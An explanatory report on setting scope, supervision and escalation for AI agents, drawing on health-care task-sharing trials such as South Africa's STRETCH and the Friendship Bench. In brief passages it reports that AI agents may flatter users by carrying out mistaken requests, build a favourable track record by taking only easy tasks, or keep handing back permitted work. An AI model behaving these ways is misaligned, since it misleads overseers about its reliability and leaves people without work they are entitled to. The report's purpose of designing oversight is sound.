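# Setting supervision and escalation boundaries for AI agents: evidence from task sharing in health care

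## Task sharing in health care and why it is compared with AI agents

Task sharing means giving clinical tasks to health workers with shorter training than those who usually do the tasks, within a team that keeps responsibility for the patient. A nurse may start patients on HIV drugs that only doctors used to prescribe, or a lay counsellor may treat depression in a clinic that has no psychiatrist. Health systems short of doctors have worked this way for decades, and researchers have tested several of these arrangements in randomised trials.

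Organisations that use AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions, such as running code or issuing a prescription) face a similar problem. They hand work to a system that is competent only within limits, and they have few people qualified to check that work. Delegation saves those people little time if they check everything, but mistakes reach patients or customers if they check nothing. Health care offers useful evidence because researchers have counted deaths, complications and recoveries under different arrangements. The comparison has limits. For example, copies of one AI model can repeat the same mistake in many places at once.

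### Definition and kinds of worker

The World Health Organization (WHO) set out the standard definition of task shifting in its 2008 *Task Shifting: global recommendations and guidelines*. *What does the literature tell us about health workers' experiences of task‐shifting* (Mijovic, McKnight and English, 2016) quotes the definition as "the rational redistribution of tasks among health workforce teams". Specific tasks move, where appropriate, from highly qualified workers to workers with shorter training and fewer qualifications, so that a health system makes better use of the staff it has.

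HIV was the immediate reason for the international push for task shifting. The first international conference on the subject was held in Addis Ababa in January 2008 and aimed to get HIV treatment to more people while expanding the health workforce, according to WHO's press release *Global health leaders convene to tackle HIV/AIDS and health worker crises* (2008). The shortage of health workers has continued beyond the HIV emergency. *Task Shifting and Task Sharing Implementation in Africa* (Okoroafor and Christmals, 2023) reports that the African region had an average of 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people in 2018, against an international threshold of 4.45. Experts interviewed by Mijovic and colleagues said that one nurse may look after 20 to 40 babies in Nairobi's newborn units. British guidelines suggest one nurse for every two to four sick babies.

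Some authors distinguish task shifting, in which one group of workers hands a task to another, from task sharing, in which different groups do the task together. In practice the two overlap, since a nurse who takes over prescribing can usually still call a doctor. In this report, "task sharing" refers to both.

Okoroafor and Christmals reviewed 61 African studies published between 2010 and 2021. More than half concerned community and primary care, and only two concerned the most specialised hospitals. HIV care was the commonest subject. Four kinds of worker recur:

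- Nurses, who have a professional qualification but traditionally work to a doctor's prescription. In the studies they start HIV treatment and manage high blood pressure and diabetes.
- Clinical officers and other non-physician clinicians, who train to diagnose and treat patients without taking a medical degree. In Ethiopia some perform caesarean sections.
- Lay counsellors, who have no professional health qualification and learn one job, such as HIV testing or a psychological treatment.
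- Community health workers, who usually work in or near patients' homes. In Madagascar they give contraceptive injections.

The WHO has also issued separate recommendations on the roles of "mid-level" and "lay" workers. Bangor University's *New WHO recommendations* describes them as the product of a structured evidence review.

Earlier reviews summarised by Mijovic and colleagues found that the quality of nurses' HIV care was comparable to that of doctors' if the nurses had adequate training and support. *Task shifting*, an article from the HIV information service aidsmap, reports that outcomes vary greatly with training and support. It concludes that the useful question is which tasks to shift, to whom and how.

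### Scope, supervision and escalation

Anyone who delegates work to a health worker or an AI agent must decide what the delegate may do alone, who checks the work and how often, and when the delegate must hand a case to someone else.

Scope is the set of tasks and cases that a worker or agent may handle without passing them on. In Burkina Faso, community health workers supply contraceptive pills and injections, while auxiliary midwives and nurses provide implants and intrauterine devices. The boundary falls where the method requires a procedure. A company might likewise let an AI agent draft replies to customers but not send them. Scope often comes with an exclusion list, which gives written criteria for removing a case before work begins. Pregnancy might exclude a patient from a nurse's blood-pressure clinic, and any mention of an injury might exclude a complaint from the agent's queue.

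Health workers can end up doing more than their official role allows. Mijovic and colleagues reviewed 13 qualitative studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that new groups of workers almost always expanded their roles quickly, which led to disputes with established staff over who was entitled to do what. Most of the studies relied on single interviews and group discussions, so they are stronger evidence that this expansion is common than that it harms patients.

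Supervision means checking, coaching and correcting delegated work, and its timing matters a lot. Suppose a nurse decides to raise a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug. Under prior review, a doctor must approve the change before it takes effect. Under retrospective review, the nurse makes the change and a doctor later reads the record, or a sample of such records. A software company has the same choice with an agent that writes code. An engineer can approve every change before it goes live, or the company can let changes go live and audit some of them.

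Prior review can stop an error before it does harm, but every case has to wait for the reviewer. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterward takes less work but can easily miss rare errors. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month and five are seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has only about a 23% chance of including any of the five. Retrospective review also finds an error only after the decision has taken effect, which is a minor problem for a draft but a serious one for a wrong dose.

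Escalation means passing a case to someone with more skill or authority. Health workers usually call it referral. In Mozambique, community health workers screen pregnant women for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure, and begin emergency care, but a woman who has it needs a hospital. The worker may miss the condition, or may recognise it and refer the woman, who then never arrives. Researchers use the term referral completion for the share of referred patients who reach the higher level of care, which excludes the cases workers missed. An AI agent that processes insurance claims can fail in the same two places. It may not detect that two documents contradict each other, or it may flag the contradiction and send the claim to an employee who leaves it unread for a week.

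The three decisions constrain one another. If the scope is narrow and the threshold for escalation is low, many cases go back to the scarce experts whose time the arrangement was meant to save.

### How to read the trials

Many trials of task sharing use cluster randomisation, in which researchers assign whole clinics or villages, rather than individual patients, to the new arrangement or the usual one. They do this because a newly trained nurse affects the care of everyone who attends the clinic. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient from elsewhere would. To get the effective sample size, researchers divide the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With 50 patients per clinic and a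 correlation of 0.02, the divisor is 1.98, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 505 independent ones. A trial with thousands of patients but few clinics can therefore be less precise than it looks.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event, such as death, occurs in two groups. The hazard is the rate of the event at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0.8 means the rate is 20% lower in the first group. The usual calculation assumes that the ratio stays roughly constant during the study.

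Any such estimate is uncertain, and researchers express that uncertainty as a confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, the interval can be read as the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

A task-sharing trial that finds no significant difference between groups has not necessarily demonstrated non-inferiority. In a hypothetical trial, patients of nurses die at 1.05 times the rate of patients of doctors, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.58. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1. But the result is not evidence of safety, because the data are also compatible with a death rate 58% higher under nurses.

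To show non-inferiority, researchers decide before the trial how much worse the new arrangement could be and still be acceptable. Suppose this margin is a hazard ratio of 1.25. A larger trial with the same estimate of 1.05 and an interval from 0.92 to 1.20 would meet the standard, because the whole interval lies below the margin. A result of 1.12, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.23, would also meet it, even though the nurses' patients did measurably worse. The margin is therefore a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in exchange for better access. A carelessly run trial can also give false reassurance. If nurses in the comparison clinics start prescribing too, the two groups will look alike whatever the effect of the policy.

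### Lamanna's emergency unit

*Task-sharing with artificial intelligence* (Lamanna, 2021), an early essay on combining task sharing with AI, proposes an emergency unit for sub-Saharan Africa. Teams of four lay workers would follow instructions from an AI system to treat patients with routine or moderately urgent problems, while doctors and nurses would treat the severe and complex cases.

Lamanna gives the example of a patient with a cough and fever. One worker follows prompts on a device to take the history and vital signs, and the system orders blood tests and a chest X-ray. Another worker draws the blood. The system interprets the results and prescribes immediate treatment, and a worker gives the patient medicine for the fever. The last member of the team rechecks the vital signs and uses a template from the system to explain the diagnosis of pneumonia. The system then prescribes antibiotics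 according to the hospital's guidelines.

This reverses the usual arrangement. The AI system supervises the lay workers, in that it directs them, but it also diagnoses and prescribes in place of a clinician. Experienced clinicians get involved when the system registers uncertainty or when a patient needs admission or transfer. Safety therefore depends heavily on the system's ability to detect cases where it may be wrong, and Lamanna lists overconfidence in inaccurate predictions among the main risks. The system also depends on what the lay workers enter, because a badly taken history or a wrong pulse rate would mislead it.

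Lamanna acknowledges that the model is hypothetical and that no data compare emergency care led by clinicians with emergency care led by AI. The estimate that almost two-thirds of patients would be suitable rests on work by Wallis and Twomey in Cape Town. The claim that AI-driven care was 39% more consistent with guidelines comes from a study by Scheitel and colleagues of a decision aid for cholesterol treatment, not emergency care. Lamanna also cites an Indian study in which IBM's Watson for Oncology agreed with a panel of cancer specialists in 93% of its recommendations, but this figure does not measure patient outcomes. The projected saving of more than 80% of the wage bill is also an estimate, and Lamanna concedes that a suitably low threshold for calling a clinician might leave clinicians with as much work as before.

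### Google DeepMind's account of delegation

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind proposed a broader framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. It covers handing work from people to AI agents, from agents to other agents, and from agents to people. They argue that delegation requires transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up the task. They draw on studies of management, aviation and medicine but ran no experiment, so their proposals are best read as hypotheses. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment system for AI agents, also describes the framework as conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation open.

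In setting scope, the framework gives most weight to how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email therefore calls for stricter control than drafting one, because it can't be undone. If nobody can readily verify the result of a task, Tomašev and colleagues would have the delegator split the task into pieces small enough to verify. For high-stakes fields, including health care, they recommend permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. They would let agents with a good record work under lighter supervision, but warn that an agent can build such a record by accepting only easy tasks.

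In research on human organisations, the span of control is the number of workers that one manager can manage effectively. For AI agents, it is the number that a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Tomašev and colleagues expect this number to vary with the field, the difficulty of the work and the consequences of mistakes, but they give no figure.

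An authority gradient is a gap in experience or standing wide enough to impede communication. The term comes from aviation, where a 1992 study by Alkov and colleagues examined its effect on American military helicopter accidents, and researchers later applied it to medical errors. A senior doctor may overestimate what a junior colleague knows and give incomplete instructions. The junior colleague may see that something is wrong and keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may lead an agent to carry out a mistaken request that it should have questioned or refused. A rule about when to escalate does little good in that case, because the agent never applies it.

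Tomašev and colleagues base their advice on escalation on whether a task is reversible. If a reversible task fails, the system can give it to another agent. If a critical, irreversible task fails, the system should stop the work or bring in a person. They also warn against asking for human approval too often. Hospital staff who hear constant false alarms stop responding to them, and Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers who receive constant approval requests to start approving by habit. They would interrupt people only for uncertain or consequential cases, which again requires the system to recognize those cases.

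Both works warn that experts may lose the skills they need to supervise. Lamanna gives the example of an emergency doctor who no longer sees ordinary asthma and so becomes less able to manage a life-threatening attack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some routine tasks that an agent could do, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

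## Nurses prescribing HIV drugs in South Africa

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers in South Africa's Free State province tested whether nurses could safely prescribe HIV drugs that only doctors had previously been allowed to prescribe. The trial, STRETCH (Streamlining Tasks and Roles to Expand Treatment and Care for HIV), included all 31 nurse-led clinics in the province's treatment programme. The researchers published the rules for which patients nurses should refer. They also counted how often nurses used their new authority, which few studies of task sharing have done.

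### Why the province ran the trial

South Africa's public health service began offering free HIV drugs in 2004. Nurses ran most of the clinics, but patients had to get their first prescription from a doctor, usually at a hospital. They then went back to the doctor every three to six months for a repeat prescription and collected monthly supplies from a nurse in between.

Many patients died before they reached the doctor. The trial's protocol, *Streamlining tasks and roles to expand treatment and care for HIV* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2008), reports on 4,570 patients followed for a year or until death. Of these, 53% died, and 87% of those who died had never started treatment. Many patients faced a long wait for a doctor, so nurses who prescribed slightly less well than doctors might still save lives by prescribing sooner.

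In 2005, provincial managers asked for nurse prescribing to become part of an existing training programme. Many people in the health service doubted that nurses could take on the responsibility, and there was no clear national policy. The province therefore agreed to introduce the change as a randomised trial (Uebel, Fairall and colleagues, 2011, *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care*).

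### The rules for passing patients to a doctor

Doctors and nurses judge how far HIV has damaged the immune system mainly by the CD4 count, the number of a certain type of white blood cell in a microlitre of blood. At the time, most adults qualified for treatment when their count fell below 200 or when they reached stage 4 disease, the most advanced stage, also known as AIDS. Nurses in the trial could start an eligible adult on standard first-line drugs unless the patient:

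- had a CD4 count under 50
- had stage 4 disease
- had taken HIV drugs before
- was taking medication for tuberculosis or another chronic illness
- was bedbound
- was pregnant.

Nurses could also renew prescriptions for patients who had been on treatment for at least six months. They referred these patients to a doctor if the CD4 count fell, the virus was detectable in the blood or a clinical problem arose. Only doctors could change the drugs. Only doctors could prescribe for children under 16, because children's doses are harder to work out. Under the protocol, the same applied to anyone who weighed under 40 kg or had a body mass index above 28, but Uebel and colleagues do not include these limits in their account of the final rules.

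In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman has a CD4 count of 160 and stage 2 disease. She has never taken HIV drugs, is not pregnant and takes only co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that protects people with HIV from other infections. No exclusion applies, so the nurse writes the prescription. A year later, a blood test detects the virus. She may have missed doses, or the virus may have become resistant. The rule requires a doctor to see her in either case, so the nurse does not have to determine the cause before referring her.

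A 41-year-old man also has a CD4 count of 160, but he has been coughing for a month. If the nurse tests him for tuberculosis and he starts treatment, a doctor must start his HIV drugs. If the nurse overlooks the cough, his record looks just like the woman's, and the nurse is allowed to prescribe them.

So the list could fail when a nurse missed a diagnosis. But most of the criteria were test results or plain facts about the patient, which nurses could apply without judging the limits of their own competence. Lamanna's proposed emergency unit would depend much more on an AI system recognising its own uncertainty. An organisation that gives an AI agent STRETCH-style criteria can have separate software check many of them before the agent begins.

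Such a list also limits how much work the delegate can take over. *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012), the main trial report, gives the CD4 counts of patients at the clinics where nurses could prescribe. Among those with a count under 200, 23% had a count under 50, so the under-50 criterion alone reserved nearly a quarter of them for doctors.

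### Phases and supervision

The researchers randomly assigned 16 clinics to have nurses prescribe HIV drugs and 15 to continue having doctors prescribe them. Nurses at nearly all the clinics had already trained in general HIV care. Those at the 16 clinics then had at least four more training sessions, each lasting an hour or two, on prescribing the drugs and recognising side effects. The province authorised 103 of them to prescribe.

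Each clinic took on the work in three phases. It trained its nurses and set up a management team, then let the nurses renew prescriptions for stable patients, and finally let them write first prescriptions. The clinic's own staff decided when to start the next phase. The researchers recommended four to six months for the whole sequence, but the pace varied widely between clinics (Georgeu, Colvin and colleagues, 2012, *Implementing nurse-initiated and managed antiretroviral treatment (NIMART) in South Africa*). Only six of the 16 clinics began first prescriptions in January 2008 as planned, and two never began them.

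Staged authorisation, which Utah has since applied to AI systems that prescribe medicines, needs a test of readiness. STRETCH relied heavily on the nurses' own judgement of whether they were ready. That is reasonable with nurses who tend to be cautious, but it would be a poor test for an AI agent whose stated confidence is a bad guide to its accuracy.

The nurses had little supervision and did not need a doctor's approval for each prescription. Doctors worked on site at five of the 16 clinics. For the other 11, the only doctors were at distant hospitals and could give less support. The trial's coordinator, a family doctor with HIV experience, typically visited each clinic once every four months in the first year and less often after that. The nurse managers who had run the training also visited when their other duties allowed.

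Nurses therefore had to ask for much of the help they got. They could phone the coordinator, a hospital doctor or a specialist hotline. Some told Georgeu and colleagues that they were too intimidated to call an expert they did not know and found it easier to contact the coordinator, so the hotline was of little use to them. This is an example of the authority gradient that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

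### What happened to the patients

Fairall and colleagues followed two groups. The 9,252 patients in the waiting group had CD4 counts of 350 or less and had not started treatment. The 6,231 patients in the treated group had been taking HIV drugs for at least six months.

| Group and outcome | Nurses could prescribe | Only doctors prescribed | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
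| Waiting: died | 18% | 19% | Adjusted hazard ratio 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Waiting: started treatment | 69% | 63% | Hazard ratio 1.14 (0.92 to 1.43) |
| Waiting: new tuberculosis diagnosis | 20% | 13% | Risk ratio 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) |
| Waiting: still in care after a year | 63% | 58% | Risk ratio 1.10 (1.04 to 1.16) |
| Treated: virus suppressed after a year | 71% | 70% | Difference 1.1 points (−2.4 to 4.6) |

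The published summary reports a slightly higher death rate in the nurses' clinics (20%) than in the comparison group (19%), but only the 20% figure leaves out patients whose fate was unknown. The table counts everyone enrolled in both groups.

The evidence is strongest for repeat prescriptions. All 16 clinics let nurses write them, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat the two groups as equivalent if their viral suppression rates differed by no more than 6 percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The rates of 71% and 70% look low partly because the researchers counted patients with no test result as unsuppressed. Among patients with a result, the rate was about 84% in both groups.

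There is also some evidence that nurses escalated the right cases. In the treated group, 161 patients at the nurses' clinics changed drugs during the trial, compared with 57 at the other clinics. Only doctors could make these changes, so the nurses had probably referred more patients who needed a change. Of the 161, 77% of those who switched to a different regimen altogether had a record of detectable virus beforehand, about the same share as at the other clinics.

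### What the deaths can show about safety

Fairall and colleagues designed the comparison of deaths to show superiority, as they hoped that faster treatment would save lives. They planned for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in one-year deaths from 30% to 24%, but did not find a fall. They had set no non-inferiority margin for deaths, so this result alone does not show that nurse prescribing is safe.

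About 19 in 100 patients died at the clinics where only doctors prescribed. Relative to that, the confidence interval runs from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to about two more, so a large increase in deaths across the whole group is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that nurses wrote few first prescriptions. Even at clinics where they had the authority to prescribe, they wrote only 965 of 3,712 (26%), and doctors wrote the rest. Nurses started treatment for just 18% of the waiting group at those clinics.

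If a first prescription from a nurse had raised a patient's death rate by 60%, and these patients would otherwise have died at the average rate, deaths in the whole group would have risen by only about 11%, which is within the confidence interval. The patients who got their first prescription from a nurse were probably healthier than average, because the exclusion list reserved the sickest for doctors, so an even larger effect could have gone unnoticed. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, and Fairall and colleagues found no outcome that was worse at the nurses' clinics. But the trial is much better evidence for the whole arrangement, including the exclusion list and the doctors, than for nurses' first prescriptions. Anyone who evaluates an AI agent should therefore record which decisions the agent made and which a person made.

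The nurses' clinics did about as well as the comparison clinics despite having less help from doctors. During the trial, the province sent more doctors to clinics to speed up treatment, and most of them went to the comparison clinics. By the middle of the trial, 73% of the comparison clinics had a doctor on site who could start treatment, compared with 44% of the nurses' clinics. According to aidsmap's *Access to HIV services can be increased by task shifting*, Fairall told a 2011 conference that the trial had compared "nurse-led doctor-poor clinics" with clinics that had substantially more support from doctors.

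Patients who entered the waiting group with CD4 counts of 201 to 350 seemed to do better at the nurses' clinics, with an adjusted hazard ratio for death of 0.70 (0.52 to 0.95). Most of them did not yet qualify for treatment, so closer monitoring and earlier detection of tuberculosis might explain any benefit. Fairall and colleagues advised caution because they had not defined the subgroup precisely in advance and the statistical evidence that the effect differed from that in sicker patients was marginal.

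In *STRETCHing HIV treatment*, Chen and Alam (2019) repeated the main analyses with the original researchers' data and reproduced the results for deaths and viral suppression. The subgroup result held under one alternative method but not under another, in which each clinic has its own underlying risk and the hazard ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04). Their work makes an error in the original calculations unlikely, but it used the same data, so it cannot make up for the small number of first prescriptions by nurses.

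### Why access did not rise as hoped

Patients at the nurses' clinics did not start treatment significantly sooner. One reason was that many nurses were hesitant at first and preferred to refer patients to a doctor, which they could always do. This is similar to an AI agent that has permission to act but keeps handing the work back.

The extra doctors at the comparison clinics also narrowed the gap, as did new treatment clinics that opened elsewhere in the province and drew patients away from clinics in the trial. Uebel, Joubert and colleagues (2013) found in *Integrating HIV Care into Primary Care Services* that eight of the 31 clinics no longer received patients from other clinics by the end of the trial.

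Drug supply was another obstacle, and giving nurses more authority did not remove it. The province ran out of money for HIV drugs and suspended most new treatment for three months from November 2008. National rules also required a pharmacist to dispense the drugs or directly supervise their dispensing. Many clinics had no pharmacist, so hospital staff had to pack each patient's drugs under the patient's name and send them to the clinic. The two clinics that never began writing first prescriptions blamed unreliable deliveries and problems such as dead telephone lines.

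### How nurses and doctors experienced the change

Georgeu and colleagues interviewed staff and managers, held group discussions with nurses and patients, and observed some of the coordinator's visits. They relied mainly on what people told them, so their evidence is stronger on confidence and workload than on the quality of prescribing.

Most nurses welcomed the new role, but their confidence grew slowly, though more easily where doctors gave strong support. Nurses at clinics without a regular doctor often relied on one another. The coordinator did far more than the researchers had planned, including settling disputes between doctors and nurses over treatment rules. Demand for that help fell as the nurses gained experience.

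Two clinics temporarily stopped nurse prescribing after patients died or developed complications soon after starting treatment. One manager described feeling guilty and wondering whether the patients would have been safe under the old system. Such deaths did not necessarily mean that a nurse had made a mistake. A typical clinic in the nurses' group enrolled 210 patients in the waiting group, and about 39 of them would die during follow-up at the trial's average death rate. No clinic could tell from a few deaths whether its nurses were doing worse than doctors would have. The trial's monitoring committee could judge this better because it had an interim analysis of results from all 31 clinics, and it recommended that the trial continue.

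Doctors did less routine work. One doctor told Georgeu and colleagues that nurses now did the follow-up and referred only the problem cases. The researchers also heard that a significant minority of doctors doubted whether nurses could manage complex cases or refer them appropriately.

Doctors passed work to people who were already busy. Data clerks sometimes weighed patients when nurses had no time. One local manager admitted to holding back on promoting HIV treatment because the clinics could not cope with more patients. In aidsmap's *Task-shifting of HIV care to nurses* (2011), Fairall describes the nurses as "very burnt out" and credits the coordinator's personal support for their willingness to take on the new duties.

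### Whether the result generalises

Later reviews add less independent evidence than their size suggests. Kredo, Adeniyi and colleagues (2014), in *Task shifting from doctors to non-doctors for initiation and maintenance*, reviewed ten African studies, including four randomised trials. They found no difference in deaths when nurses both start and continue treatment (risk ratio 0.96, 0.82 to 1.12). They rated this evidence as high quality, but it came from a single trial, STRETCH. They also made their conclusion conditional on nurses having specific training and organisational support.

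In two of the review's cohort studies, however, with 39,160 patients in total, deaths were 23% more common when nurses or clinical officers started the treatment. These studies did not assign patients at random, and the clinics may also have differed in how well they tracked deaths. About 30% of patients in doctor-led care disappeared from the records within a year, against 9% of the others, and some of the missing patients had probably died. When Kredo and colleagues counted deaths and disappearances together, the total was 39% of patients in doctor-led care and 28% of the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. The cohort studies are a reason for caution, but they are weak evidence of harm.

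An exclusion list can also distort such comparisons. In a Malawian programme that aidsmap describes, nurses were supposed to treat only patients with milder disease, while clinical officers treated the sicker ones. About 20% of the clinical officers' patients died within two years, against less than 5% of the nurses' patients. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared only patients who had been relatively healthy at the start. Even in that group, nurses would have referred patients who later became seriously ill. For the same reason, an AI agent that passes on its hardest cases will look better than the people who receive them.

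*Non-physician clinician provided HIV treatment results in equivalent outcomes as physician-provided care* (Emdin, Chong and Millson, 2013) combined nine studies, two of them randomised, and estimated a hazard ratio for death of 1.05 (0.88 to 1.26). The title is too confident, since the data are compatible with a death rate 26% higher with non-physician care. Emdin and colleagues point out that most of the studies did not measure how much prescribing the nurses did. In those studies, as in STRETCH, doctors may have started most of the patients on treatment.

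The evidence on continuing treatment that a doctor has started is broader. Kredo and colleagues found two trials in which nurses continued the treatment, with a risk ratio for death of 0.89 (0.59 to 1.32). In a Ugandan trial, trained field workers visited patients at home, and the risk ratio was 1.0 (0.62 to 1.62). Neither result suggests harm, but deaths were few and the intervals are wide. Viral suppression was similar between groups in all three trials. There is much less evidence from rich countries. *HIV Care for Adolescents and Young Adults* (Barr, Courtwright and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in viral suppression between American patients treated by nurse practitioners and those treated by doctors, but it covered only 109 people, who were not randomly assigned.

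In 2010, before the final results were available, South Africa began extending nurse prescribing to the whole country, with a target of 6,000 trained nurses by March 2011. Government figures for eight provinces, reported by aidsmap, show that 7,492 nurses had trained but only 1,743 (23%) were starting patients on treatment. In KwaZulu-Natal the share was 6.5%. Elizabeth Mokoka, a nurse who worked for an organisation that trains health workers, attributed the slow start to delays in arranging mentors and preparing clinics, and to poor coordination between training nurses and opening the clinics where they were to prescribe.

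## Lay counsellors treating depression

Unlike the nurses in STRETCH, lay counsellors who treat depression have no professional qualification and no blood test to show when a patient needs a doctor. They also work in private conversation, so supervisors have little to check afterwards. Programmes in Zimbabwe and India have dealt with these problems mainly by giving counsellors a manual, scoring patients' symptoms on questionnaires and recording sessions.

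### Three trials

*Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, which then had only 10 psychiatrists for 13 million people. The trial randomised 24 clinics in Harare and enrolled 573 patients who had screened positive for depression or anxiety. At half the clinics, lay health workers offered six sessions of problem-solving therapy on a bench outside. They were women with an average age of 53 who already worked for the city, and they had nine days' training. Patients could also join a support group that met to talk and crochet bags for sale.

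*Effectiveness of an intervention led by lay health counsellors* (Patel, Weiss and colleagues, 2010) reports the MANAS trial, which had 2,796 patients at 24 clinics in Goa, India. Half the clinics were public and half were private. The counsellors shared the work with the clinic's doctor, who could prescribe antidepressants, and with a visiting psychiatrist.

*The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 495 patients with more severe depression from ten public health centres in Goa. The trial randomised individual patients rather than clinics. The counsellors used behavioural activation, which helps people return to activities they find rewarding or useful.

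Patients in the comparison groups received "enhanced usual care", meaning the clinic's ordinary treatment with additions such as guidelines for the doctor or information for the patient.

| Trial and outcome | With counsellors | Usual care | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench: symptom score at 6 months (0 to 14) | 3.8 | 8.9 | Difference −4.9 (−5.6 to −4.1) |
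| Friendship Bench: symptoms of depression at 6 months | 13.7% | 49.9% | Risk ratio 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) |
| MANAS, all clinics: recovered at 6 months | 65.0% | 52.9% | Risk ratio 1.22 (1.00 to 1.47) |
| MANAS, public clinics: recovered | 65.9% | 42.5% | Risk ratio 1.55 (1.02 to 2.35) |
| MANAS, private clinics: recovered | 64.1% | 65.9% | Risk ratio 0.95 (0.74 to 1.22) |
| Healthy Activity Program: Beck depression score at 3 months | 20.0 | 27.5 | Difference −7.6 (−10.3 to −4.9) |
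| Healthy Activity Program: remission at 3 months | 64% | 39% | Risk ratio 1.61 (1.34 to 1.93) |

The difference in Beck scores is 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate effect. About one extra patient went into remission for every four who were offered the programme. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* reports that the difference in scores had narrowed to 4.5 points after a year. It narrowed because the comparison group improved, while the counsellors' patients kept their gains.

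The trials show that lay counselling was better than what these patients would otherwise have had, which for most was no psychological treatment. That is an easier standard than the one in STRETCH, where the nurses' patients could already get the same drugs from a doctor. None of the counselling trials compared lay counsellors with psychologists. The outcomes also depend on patients' reports of their own symptoms, and patients who liked their counsellor may have given more favourable answers. The interviewers in Harare were not supposed to know which clinics offered counselling, but Chibanda and colleagues concede that the interviewers could have noticed the bench.

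Recent reviews have focused on how such programmes run. A 2025 review of the Friendship Bench, *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, found strong evidence that the programme is acceptable and feasible, but all seven studies came from Zimbabwe. In the latest systematic review, *Delivering low-intensity psychological interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Kurniawan, Nova and colleagues (2026) examined the experiences of lay workers because researchers know much less about the emotional demands of the work than about its effect on patients' symptoms.

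### Public and private clinics in MANAS

About 65% of the MANAS patients who had a counsellor recovered, whether they attended a public or a private clinic. In the comparison groups, which had no counsellor, 65.9% of patients recovered at private clinics and 42.5% at public ones.

Private doctors were probably already doing much of what the counsellors added. Patients at public clinics had little privacy and might see a different doctor at each visit, while private patients usually saw the same doctor behind a closed door, as *The integration of the treatment for common mental disorders in primary care* explains. Shinde, Andrew and colleagues (2013) interviewed 115 patients for *The impact of a lay counselor led collaborative care intervention*. The most common complaint at public clinics was that doctors did not listen. Private patients often described a doctor who had known their family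 for years. Among patients who had a counsellor, 81% at public clinics found the conversations beneficial, compared with 50% at private ones.

Recruitment may also have affected the results. Patel, Weiss and colleagues (2011) report in *Lay health worker led intervention for depressive and anxiety disorders in India* that they wrote to more than 400 private doctors and got few replies. The doctors who joined were probably unusually committed to treating depression and anxiety, so their patients may have done better than private patients generally.

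Only six private clinics had a counsellor, and the confidence interval is compatible with a modest benefit there. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI agent may improve results in a pilot at an understaffed office but add nothing where experienced people already do the work well.

### What the counsellor does

The Friendship Bench gives its workers a detailed script, which Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues (2015), in *The Friendship Bench programme*, set out in the trial's protocol. With the checks that the trial added, a course of treatment runs as follows:

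1. The patient answers the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions developed in Zimbabwe. A score of nine or more qualifies the patient for counselling.
2. In a first session of up to an hour, the worker explains the score, listens to the patient's story and lists the problems. The patient chooses one to work on.
3. The two look for a specific, achievable solution, and the patient agrees to try it before they next meet.
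4. Later sessions last 30 to 45 minutes. If the plan failed, they identify the obstacle and start again.
5. After the third session, the worker repeats the questionnaire. A psychiatrist assesses anyone whose score has risen by a point or more, or who has thoughts of suicide.
6. After the sixth session, the worker refers anyone who has not improved to a supervisor.

Solutions have to come from the patient, and the script includes the instruction "don't tell client what to do". The workers do not prescribe drugs. The trial excluded people with psychosis, dementia or suicidal intent, and anyone already in psychiatric care.

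The Healthy Activity Program allows six sessions, plus up to two more if the patient still has a high score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, and has not become more active. The counsellor can then refer the patient to a specialist. MANAS counsellors had more discretion because they judged which patients needed more than basic education about the illness. A doctor then decided whether to prescribe antidepressants.

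With a limit on sessions, a counsellor does not have to recognise that the treatment is failing. An organisation could similarly cap how many times an AI agent retries a task before a person takes over. The questionnaire works like the CD4 count in STRETCH but is less objective, because a patient can conceal symptoms, perhaps out of politeness to the counsellor asking the questions.

### Selection and tests of competence

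*Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) describes how a programme in Goa selected counsellors from 188 people who answered advertisements for the job. Thirty-one completed a three-week course, and the programme selected 20 of them after role-plays and a written exam with a pass mark of 80%. Nineteen began supervised practice with patients, 12 reached the required standard and 11 took part in the Healthy Activity Program trial. *Scaling up interventions for depression in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that the programme in Harare chose the best 24 of the 300 lay health workers employed by the city for its trial. Because both trials used selected counsellors, we should not expect the same results from a programme that puts every trainee to work.

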